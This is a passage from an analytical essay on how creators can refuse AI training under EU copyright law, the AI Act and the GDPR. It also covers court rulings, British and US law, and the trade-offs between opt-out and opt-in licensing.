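Rightholders cannot opt out of text and data mining for scientific research, which Article 3 of the directive permits under a separate exception. A research organisation may therefore be free to copy the newspaper's article despite a reservation that would stop a commercial developer.

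The EU's AI Act adds a duty for companies that place general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must provide for identifying and complying with Article 4(3) reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where appropriate. A regulator enforces this duty, so enforcement does not depend on the newspaper suing.

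The AI Act's duty may also matter for models trained abroad. Copyright is largely territorial, so a company that does all its copying in the United States can argue that European copyright law does not apply to those copies. But the AI Act's duty depends on where the company offers the model.

### What AI companies have promised

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that AI companies can use to show they comply with the Act. In Measure 1.3 of its copyright chapter, by Peukert and Castets-Renard (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025), signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it. They also promise to follow later versions if the IETF shows that both AI companies and publishers can implement them.

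The measure also covers other machine-readable opt-outs that an international or European standards body has adopted. Opt-outs without that status can qualify if they are technically workable, widely used by rightholders, and generally agreed on through discussions at EU level.

Signatories also promise to publish information about their crawlers, handle complaints from rightholders and not bypass paywalls. They are only encouraged to ensure that refusing training does not directly harm a site's place in their search engines. Britain's competition authority went further and forbade Google from lowering a publisher's ranking for refusing grounding.

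The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the copyright duty. Meta, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list. A company that has not signed may still obey opt-outs. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Meta's crawler obeyed robots.txt, although ByteDance's ignored it.

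| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(3), copyright directive | Anyone relying on the general mining exception, through national law | Rightholders, in national courts |
| Article 53(1)(c), AI Act | Companies placing general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission's AI Office |
| Measure 1.3, Code of Practice | Nobody by law; companies promise to follow it by signing | The AI Office can take it into account when it checks compliance with the Act |

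Peukert and Castets-Renard state that following the Code does not mean complying with copyright law. Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf, so it does not cover an archive that Common Crawl made independently. A developer could train on Common Crawl's June archive and keep its promise about robots.txt without checking for the newspaper's refusal in September.

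The developer could still break copyright law, which the Code leaves in force for material that third parties have scraped. Downloading the archive the following spring makes a new copy, so the newspaper could argue that its September reservation covers that copy. The developer might answer that the archive contained no reservation.

Measure 1.3 also concerns crawling for text and data mining and model training. It may therefore not cover ChatGPT-User's visits for individual users.

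Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared training opt-out in October 2026, but the IETF has not adopted it, so the Code does not clearly oblige signatories to follow it yet. However, a newspaper that publishes the opt-out has refused training in a form that software can process. A court might therefore treat it as a valid reservation of rights even before the companies begin to honour it.

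### Has anyone enforced the AI Act's copyright duty?

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model and require a company to correct its practices. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask the company to withdraw a model from the market.

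Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply, according to the guide on compliancehub.wiki.

The office does not appear to have publicly used its new powers to enforce a copyright opt-out. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and can use formal powers if the talks are not enough. The talks it mentions concern dangerous capabilities and other systemic risks. Shortly before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office was expected to begin with priorities such as safety and security.

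Article 53 is therefore binding, but no AI company has yet been publicly penalized for violating the article's opt-out requirement, whereas businesses in California have been penalized for ignoring Global Privacy Control.

### What counts as machine-readable?

The newspaper could refuse data mining in a clearly worded sentence in its terms of use. Whether that sentence is machine-readable depends on what software must be able to do with it. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares three national rulings on this question.

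In *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, decided in late 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held that Article 4(3) does not require one technical standard, but automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation.

Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court took a much broader view in October 2025. It accepted an opt-out written as a ban on scraping or data mining in a website's privacy or data policy, published as an ordinary web page. Under this approach, putting a refusal online is nearly enough to make it machine-readable. Creators could opt out easily, but developers would have to find and interpret differently worded policies on millions of websites. Neither the Dutch nor the Danish case involved AI training.

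The third case, *Kneschke v LAION*, concerned photographs that the nonprofit LAION had copied while building LAION-5B. LAION used an existing AI model to check whether the descriptions in its dataset matched the pictures. It did not train an image generator on those copies, so the case concerned preparing a dataset rather than training a model.

In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The photographs in the case came from a platform whose terms contained a reservation in plain language. The court also suggested that these terms might be machine-readable, because large language models can process ordinary text.

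The Hamburg appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but it held that both the research exception and the general one applied. It reasoned that a reservation is machine-readable only if software can interpret it well enough to exclude the work automatically. The platform's terms did not mention text and data mining by name, so a program would have had to determine whether they covered it.

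The appeal court judged this by the technology available in the second half of 2021, when language models that could interpret such terms were not widely available. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying done in 2025. A reservation that was invalid for copying done in 2021 may therefore be valid now with the same wording.

Even if software can read the terms, that may not be enough to make an opt-out binding. LAION argued that software must find, understand and classify a reservation without risk of error. That standard is demanding, since even lawyers disagree about what contracts mean. But a lower one would leave developers unsure whether their software had interpreted a refusal as a court later would. A shared vocabulary would help, but IETF participants are still arguing over one.

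German law may accept some plain-language refusals. JBB's *Text and Data Mining Reservation* notes that the legislature expected reservations in website terms or legal notices to be valid under certain conditions. The Hamburg judgment makes those conditions more important.

A robots.txt rule fits the Hamburg test better than a sentence in the terms of use, because ordinary crawler software can act on it without interpreting prose. A rule that disallows GPTBot clearly applies to OpenAI's training crawler, but another developer could argue that it doesn't cover other crawlers or data mining in general. The older TDMRep signal states a general reservation more directly, but fewer crawlers may check for it.

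A crawler can miss a refusal even when it is in robots.txt. ScrapingBee's *Parsing TDMRep and AI.txt* shows that the *New York Times* has put an express Article 4 reservation in a comment at the top of its file. Software that reads robots.txt skips comments and acts only on the rules. The comment might satisfy the Danish court, but it would be a weak basis for an opt-out under the Hamburg test if the newspaper had no crawler rules.

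The Hamburg ruling may not be final. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to the web company Xictron. Until a higher court settles the question, creators are safer using both a robots.txt rule and a clearly worded reservation.

### The first AI case at the EU's highest court

The EU's Court of Justice could resolve the differences between national courts, but it has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher sued over Google's Gemini chatbot. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating.

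The publisher's main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarise it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a special pool, gave its measurements and mentioned critics of the plan, although none of this was in the original article.

Like Company also claimed that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used the articles this way. Like Company had also relied on a right that covers online uses of press publications, and in Szpunar's view training is not an online use.

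He nevertheless gave a provisional view that the text and data mining exception generally covers the training of language models. If the Court agrees in this or a later case, Article 4(3) will be a firmer legal basis for training opt-outs. Such a ruling would also confirm that developers may train on the work of creators who have not opted out.

Szpunar treated chatbot answers differently. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thought a chatbot could infringe a publisher's right if it got round an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall. It could also infringe if its answer reused the article's wording or manner of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needed the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary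 probably does not meet this test.

A newspaper that relies only on robots.txt may struggle to use the part of the test about technical barriers. Blocking crawlers on the server fits that part better.

Google argued that publishers who leave articles open to everyone implicitly allow chatbots to use them. Szpunar rejected this argument, partly because Google uses the same crawlers for search and its chatbot, so a publisher may leave the crawlers unblocked only to stay in search results.

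Schrepel (2026) argues in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that this fact undermines another part of the opinion, where Szpunar wrote that publishers are in a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their articles and publishers can block access. But a publisher that blocks Google's crawler risks losing most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on someone else's article. Schrepel's objection is convincing for Google but less convincing for OpenAI, which runs separate crawlers for search and training.

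### Which signals will developers have to recognise?

Creators can refuse data mining in any appropriate way, but developers need to know which signals to look for. The Commission has been trying to draw up a list of generally accepted opt-out protocols for the AI Act and the Code. A consultation was under way by December 2025, and the Commission planned two workshops to reach agreement. Wham reports that participants disagreed at the first, in June 2026, and that the Commission then delayed the second.

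Wham made this criticism in September 2026 on a website run by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. In Wham's view, none of the seven protocols under consideration is suitable, and the Commission seems especially interested in two that would not work.

One of them is TDMRep, which Wham considers no more useful than robots.txt. The two can also conflict. For example, a newspaper might use TDMRep to reserve all data mining while its robots.txt lets GPTBot in, which would leave OpenAI unsure what the newspaper wanted. Wham also doubts that crawlers could turn the licensing terms linked through TDMRep into instructions across the whole web.

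The other protocol, CAWG, attaches a refusal to a picture or other file, together with a signed record of where the file came from. Wham objects that such a record may identify the camera or software without showing who owns the copyright. It could also include personal details, which might endanger journalists and whistleblowers.

These are real technical problems, but CCIA's members also benefit if they have fewer signals to follow. The international standards that Wham prefers would build on robots.txt, so they would do little to help the illustrator whose heron appears on a fan's website. A developer could resolve many contradictions between signals by following the stricter one. This would prevent some AI uses that publishers had meant to allow, but the developer would not copy anything against a publisher's stated wishes.

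Wham complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of the workshops. The complaint concerns CCIA's own exclusion, but it also matters because Measure 1.3 requires general agreement through an inclusive process before some signals bind signatories. Companies that were poorly represented could therefore dispute whether the result qualifies.

The list would not limit how creators can reserve their rights, because Measure 1.3 expressly preserves their right to use any appropriate method. An unlisted signal could therefore be valid in a copyright lawsuit even if a company had not promised to look for it.

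### When the page contains personal data

The GDPR may give robots.txt some legal weight for a different reason. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping for generative AI. In its summary, the board recommends that developers avoid websites that block scraping with robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHAs (Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*).

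The recommendation is one of several ways for developers to collect less personal data. Others include using synthetic data and leaving out websites aimed at minors. The draft covers training new models and fine-tuning existing ones. It applies to developers that scrape the web themselves, hire someone else to do it or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped, so it deals more directly with third-party data than the Code's promise about crawlers does.

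If the newspaper's article on knee injuries names a patient and describes an operation, a developer that copies it processes the patient's personal data. Ignoring the newspaper's robots.txt could then count against the developer when a regulator assesses whether the scraping complied with the GDPR. The heron drawing may contain no personal data, in which case the guidelines would not help the illustrator. The guidelines also do not make robots.txt a copyright reservation.

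The patient also has no control over the newspaper's robots.txt file. If the newspaper allows AI crawlers, its file does not express the patient's wishes, though the patient still has rights under the GDPR. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects to using a file written for robots as evidence of what people want, and warns that the guidelines could create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells web scraping services and could lose business under stricter rules, but its point about whose wishes the file records is sound.

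The public consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the board may change the text before adopting a final version. These guidelines explain how authorities understand the GDPR, but the binding duties come from the regulation.

### The United States

American copyright law has no counterpart to Article 4(3). Whether developers need permission depends mainly on fair use, which courts decide by weighing factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A robots.txt opt-out, or the lack of one, does not automatically settle the question.

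The courts have not settled how fair use applies to AI training. Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use in June 2025, but one of them said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a company that had used Westlaw's case summaries to build a rival legal search tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in AI lawsuits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

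A creator might also rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In *Healthcare Advocates v Harding* (2007), a law firm had viewed archived web pages that a robots.txt file was supposed to keep out of public view. A federal court in Pennsylvania held that the file counted as a technological measure "in this situation". But the court found that the firm had not circumvented it, because the archive's system had malfunctioned and shown the pages.

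That reasoning does not easily apply to AI crawlers. In *Harding*, the Internet Archive had built its system to withhold pages when it found a robots.txt file disallowing access, but the newspaper's server sends the article whether or not the crawler has read the file. In Ziff Davis's lawsuit against OpenAI, a federal judge in New York rejected the claim that robots.txt controls access in the sense the law requires.

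Website owners have also used property law against crawlers. In 2000 a court ordered Bidder's Edge, which collected auction listings, to stop crawling eBay's servers because the crawling amounted to trespass. Such a claim is about the use of the server, so it would not help the illustrator whose picture a crawler took from the fan's site.

### Proving that a developer ignored the opt-out

The GDPR requires companies to prove that they had consent, but a creator who sues over AI training has to show that they own the work and produce evidence that the developer copied it. If the developer relies on the text and data mining exception, the court then has to decide whether a valid reservation of rights was in place when the copying happened.

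The newspaper can prove the date of its reservation by keeping old versions of its robots.txt file. Web archives may also hold copies. The newspaper can use its server logs as evidence of the copying. A request under the name GPTBot from one of OpenAI's published IP addresses would be good evidence that OpenAI had fetched the article.

The newspaper may not need to prove that OpenAI trained a model on the article, because copying it without permission can itself be an infringement. But OpenAI could say that it made the copy for another lawful purpose, and the logs would not show how the copy was used. The logs would also be useless if the developer had obtained the article from Common Crawl or used a crawler that hid its identity.

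The illustrator faces a harder task because any logs for the copied heron would be on the fan's server, and the fan may have deleted them. Even if the illustrator obtained them, a refusal on the illustrator's own website might not count as a reservation for the fan's copy.

A chatbot's answers don't reliably show what its model was trained on, because the chatbot can invent details or repeat facts it found through a search. A website's owner could plant different details for each crawler, as Seiden and colleagues did, but would have to do so before the crawl. Even then, this method alone can't show whether a detail came from training or from a later search.

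Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act helps creators somewhat by requiring companies to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The Commission's template for this summary includes the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. That list might include a major newspaper's domain but would probably omit the illustrator's small website.

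Even if the summary lists a newspaper's domain, it does not show which articles the company copied, or whether it copied them before or after the newspaper opted out. If the summary names Common Crawl or LAION-5B, a creator can search that dataset for their work, but the developer may have filtered the work out before training. The summary is therefore more useful for deciding whom to question than for proving a breach.

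Companies that signed the Code must accept electronic complaints, but these have to be precise and well supported, and the rightholder may not have the evidence. EU law also lets courts order disclosure of certain information in infringement cases, but a creator normally has to start legal proceedings and justify the request first. A national newspaper can afford this more easily than an individual illustrator.

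## Would asking permission first work better?

An opt-in rule for AI training would protect creators who never learn that they can refuse, and it would spare the rest from refusing on every website. By itself, it would not stop developers from copying without permission or let creators see when developers had done so. The EU's cookie rule has required permission since 2009, but many websites still start tracking before they get it.

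### Newton-Rex's case against opt-outs

In his November 2024 essay *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, the composer Ed Newton-Rex made ten objections to opt-outs. Several rest on evidence that few people use them. When the music company AudioSparx made a training deal with Stability AI and let its members opt out, only 10% did. In July 2024, 16% of the 100 most visited websites using Cloudflare blocked AI crawlers, as did about 3% of the top million. More than 40% of the 100 leading English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers in February 2024, over a year after ChatGPT's release.

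Newton-Rex contrasts these figures with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% of whom said AI developers must ask copyright holders before using their work. He concludes that most people who could opt out do not know they can. Some teachers on Udemy, an online course platform, heard about its opt-out only after the deadline had passed.

The gap between the poll and the opt-out rates is only a rough measure of ignorance, because a musician may want to be asked and then say yes, and some AudioSparx members may have welcomed the deal. But under an opt-out, a musician who agreed looks the same as one who never read the email. The EU's Court of Justice rejected Planet49's pre-ticked box for a similar reason.

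Newton-Rex also objects that opt-outs can miss copies on other people's websites, and he gives an example that no website signal can cover. Meta has said it may train AI on images from its smart glasses. If someone wearing them looks at a poster of the heron drawing, the glasses can capture the picture without accessing a website or a file's metadata.

Individuals also have to do the work of opting out. Newton-Rex has published recordings on at least eight services, sheet music through two publishers, and articles in newspapers and journals. He would have to find an opt-out for each and repeat the process for every new work. Copyright, by contrast, protects a work automatically in countries such as Britain.

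Even a creator who does all this may be too late. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still offering it in November 2024, so a refusal sent in September 2022 would have had no effect on that model for more than two years. Developers also train new models on material that older models generated, so a creator's work can influence a new model even if the developer removes that work from the training data.

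One of the ten objections is weaker now. Newton-Rex argued that publishers who refused training would also disappear from search, but they can now refuse training by OpenAI or Google and still appear in those companies' search results.

### Permission with conditions

Asking once, before training, still forces creators to accept or refuse all later uses of the model together. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) propose checking permission again each time someone asks a model to generate something. The researchers work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large record label.

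In this design, one program identifies any works or people named in the user's request. A second program looks them up in a registry where creators have stated their conditions. The model produces the result only if the request meets all of those conditions. If a named work is missing from the registry, the system treats permission as refused. Creators can change or withdraw permission, or grant it for a limited time, and can be paid when someone uses their work.

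In the paper's example, a user wants the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes allows people to combine her voice with their own original songs, but not with someone else's, so the system would turn down the request and suggest an alternative that she permits.

A withdrawal in this system would take effect at the next request, without retraining the model. But the registry can check only what a request names. If a user asks for "a heron in watercolour", the model might use what it learned from the illustrator's drawing, and the registry would have nothing to look up. Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre.

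The paper also leaves open who would run the registry, what happens when a song's co-owners disagree, and how to stop users from disguising their requests. Payments might go mostly to artists who are already famous, because users ask for them by name. The paper describes a design and does not test whether software could apply the conditions accurately.

### Britain drops its preferred option

In December 2024 the British government proposed a copyright exception, similar to the EU's, that would let developers train on works they had lawful access to unless the rightholder opted out. Its consultation received 11,520 responses. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 3% of respondents supported this option, while 81% wanted to require developers to get a licence in all cases. Most responses came from rightholders and the creative industries,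 and many used template letters, so the percentages do not measure public opinion.

Some AI developers opposed the proposal for the opposite reason. They expected that if opting out became easy, so many rightholders would do it that the exception would be of little use.

On 18 March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. In the UK Government's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), a statement to Parliament, it said that it had no preferred option at all. It promised further work in four areas:

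- a summer consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn
- a review of how creators can control their work online, including what developers should disclose about training data
- a working group on helping independent creators to license their work

Earlier in March, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) had urged the government to rule out the opt-out exception and adopt a "licensing-first" approach, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). The government replied on 15 May that it had no current plans to amend copyright legislation, according to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries*.

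Much of the promised work was late by the autumn. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to the minister for the creative industries to ask when the government would launch the replica consultation and publish the review of creator control (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, which a government reorganisation had left unclear. The government has not decided whether to legislate on disclosure or create a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research.

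Britain's existing law works much like an opt-in rule, although Britain has not introduced a new one. A developer that copies the newspaper's article in Britain for commercial training generally needs permission, whether or not the newspaper has objected. But large developers mostly train their models elsewhere. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which assesses the options' economic effects, reports no known frontier model training in British data centres.

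British law only partly covers those foreign models. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court accepted that importing a model trained abroad could infringe copyright if the model contained copies of protected works. It found that Stable Diffusion contained no such copies, but that ruling was under appeal in March 2026. The Lords committee blamed widespread unlicensed use and a lack of transparency rather than outdated copyright law, according to SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026).

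### What happened when cookies needed permission

The cookie rule already gives European web users the default that Newton-Rex wants for creators, but companies often broke the rule. Many websites started tracking users before they answered, and the retailer Fnac chose not to ask its app's users at all.

Requiring consent also gave companies a reason to make accepting easier than refusing, and their banners often did. Something similar could happen with AI training. Reddit's terms of service give it a licence to use people's posts, and it has made deals that let Google and OpenAI train on them. If the portfolio platform had similar terms, the illustrator might have "agreed" to training by opening an account.

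The Council of Music Makers, which represents musicians and songwriters, raised this problem in the British consultation. It wants permission to be "explicit, specific and meaningful" and does not want companies to infer it from general terms in old contracts. Without such a requirement, an opt-in rule could protect record labels and platforms better than the people who made the work.

However, the cookie rule probably did reduce tracking somewhat. Requiring consent also helps when a regulator acts, because a company without consent cannot defend itself by saying that the user never objected. The tracking record is therefore a reason to doubt that companies would follow an opt-in rule without enforcement, but not a reason to prefer an opt-out.

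### What changes when silence means no

The default rule determines who loses out when a creator doesn't respond. Under an opt-out rule, an illustrator who has never heard of robots.txt loses control of the heron drawing. If the developer needs permission first, it has to do without the drawing until it reaches the illustrator. It also loses the work of people who would have agreed but never answered, such as a hobby photographer who would be pleased to contribute.

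An opt-in rule would also simplify some court cases. Judges would not have to decide whether a refusal was machine-readable, an issue in the Hamburg case against LAION, because the developer would have to produce a licence or show that an exception applied.

But the creator would still have to prove ownership and copying. Getty Images, a large picture agency, said it had spent millions of pounds on its case against one AI company, and blamed the cost on the lack of transparency requirements. Individual artists often do not know whether they have a case. In one survey cited in the UK Government's assessment, 22% of artists said that developers had trained AI on their work, and 63% were unsure.

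The default matters most for orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find. Say the heron drawing came from an unsigned magazine page and nobody can trace its artist. An opt-out rule would let developers use it because nobody would object, while a strict opt-in rule would keep it out of training indefinitely, even if the artist would not have minded.

British law has two ways around this problem. The government can license an orphan work itself. It can also authorise extended collective licensing, in which an organisation that represents many creators of one kind of work licenses all works of that kind, including those by non-members. Such a scheme would make large-scale licensing much easier, but non-members who objected would again have to opt out, although they might at least be paid. No such scheme was operating in Britain in March 2026.

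### The cost of asking

A language model's training data can come from billions of pages by millions of people, few of whom have provided contact details for licensing requests. Common Crawl's June 2026 archive contained 2.10 billion pages. If finding each page's owner and agreeing terms cost $1, getting permission for the whole archive would cost $2.1 billion before any creator was paid. The real figure could be lower, since one owner may have thousands of pages, or higher, since one page can contain the work of several people.

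Technology companies told the British government that a single work usually adds so little to a model that its fair price would be tiny. If so, negotiating a licence could easily cost more than the licence itself. Collective licensing reduces this cost by letting a developer deal with one organisation. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency is preparing a collective licence for AI training, but Anthropic and Meta expressed doubts about collective schemes in the consultation.

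Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, warned that licensing would favour the biggest developers. Some of these developers also own social networks, so they can train on their users' posts without buying anything. Newton-Rex's preferred rule could therefore strengthen the companies that creators most distrust.

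This objection is stronger for new general-purpose models than for the work most British startups do. According to the UK Government's report, these startups usually adapt an existing model with a smaller, specialised dataset, which is easier to license. But if Britain also applied its copyright law to foreign models, their developers might delay releases or leave the British market. That would harm the startups that build on those models as well.

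OpenAI and Anthropic both asked Britain for a broad exception with no opt-out. OpenAI stressed that companies need legal certainty before investing billions, and Anthropic argued that the exception would also improve safety, reduce bias and increase competition. Both would save money under such a rule, but the cost of getting permission to use billions of works is still real.

Researchers have a different complaint. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, argued that anyone with lawful access to a work should have the same right to analyse it by machine as to read it. A team searching thousands of scientific papers for drug candidates does not produce anything that competes with those papers. Software that detects harmful material online also has to analyse that material, and its makers are unlikely to ask for permission.

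An opt-in rule could exempt such uses, as British law already does for data mining in non-commercial research. Emily Hudson of Oxford and James Parish of King's College London suggested widening Britain's research exceptions to support advancing knowledge rather than "look-alike essays". The hard cases are projects that begin as university research and later become commercial products. RELX, a large scientific publisher, wants developers to obtain licences before they move from research to commercial use.

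India's government has proposed paying creators without asking their permission. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and would pay royalties once they sold the resulting system. This would avoid billions of negotiations, but creators who objected to AI could not refuse. Musicians would get the payment that 93% of them wanted in Newton-Rex's poll, but developers would not have to ask first, as 95% wanted.

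### Who gets paid under the licences that exist?

Some developers already ask permission and pay for licences. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, counted the licensing deals publicly announced between March 2023 and February 2025. News publishers made 68% of them, image companies 14% and academic publishers 7%. The UK Government's report gives estimated or reported values for several deals.

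| Licensor | Reported value |
|---|---|
| News Corp, to OpenAI | About £40 million a year |
| Smaller news publishers | About £4 million a year |
| Wiley, academic publisher, several deals | $21–23 million |
| Taylor & Francis, academic publisher, one deal | At least $10 million |
| HarperCollins, book publisher | $5,000 per title, shared equally with the author |

HarperCollins reportedly asked its authors before including their books in an AI training deal, and offered those who agreed $2,500 per book. This is one of the few cases where the public knows what an individual would earn. Most contracts are private, and many cover archives that are not freely available on the web, so it is hard to infer from these prices what a developer would pay for an ordinary web page.

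The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and other creators, said that few deals had benefited individuals and that the payments would be very small. Small companies have done somewhat better. The Independent Publishers Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it.

A permission rule would probably increase licensing, because developers could no longer get the same material for free. The illustrator might still earn little, but would gain the legal right to be left out without having to ask.

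### Which problems would remain?

An opt-in rule would remove several of Newton-Rex's objections. Creators would not have to learn about a signal, keep a list of crawlers, meet a deadline or repeat their refusal for each new work. Small creators would start with the same legal protection as large publishers.

Copies on other websites would be less of a problem but would still cause errors. The fan has no right to license the heron drawing, so a developer that took it from the fan page would not have permission. But if the fan had posted it on a platform that licenses its users' posts, the developer might wrongly believe it had permission. The illustrator would then have a stronger legal claim than under an opt-out rule, but would first have to discover the mistake.

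Other problems arise because the developer holds the evidence, as tracking companies did. Under either rule, the illustrator cannot inspect the training data, check whether the developer deleted a file, or trace the drawing's influence through material that an older model generated. Permission can also expire or be limited to certain uses, and only the developer's records would show whether the developer had kept to those terms.

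Disclosure rules address this problem more directly than a change of default. In the British consultation, over 90% of those who answered the question said developers should disclose their training sources. Creative groups generally wanted enough detail to identify individual works, while technology companies preferred summaries, arguing that listing every work would be costly and could reveal trade secrets. Edward Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for a legal duty to disclose. In August 2026 the government told its supporters that a review of creator control would consider best practice on disclosure. Even under a legal duty, a developer would write its own list, so someone outside the company would need the power to check it against the data.
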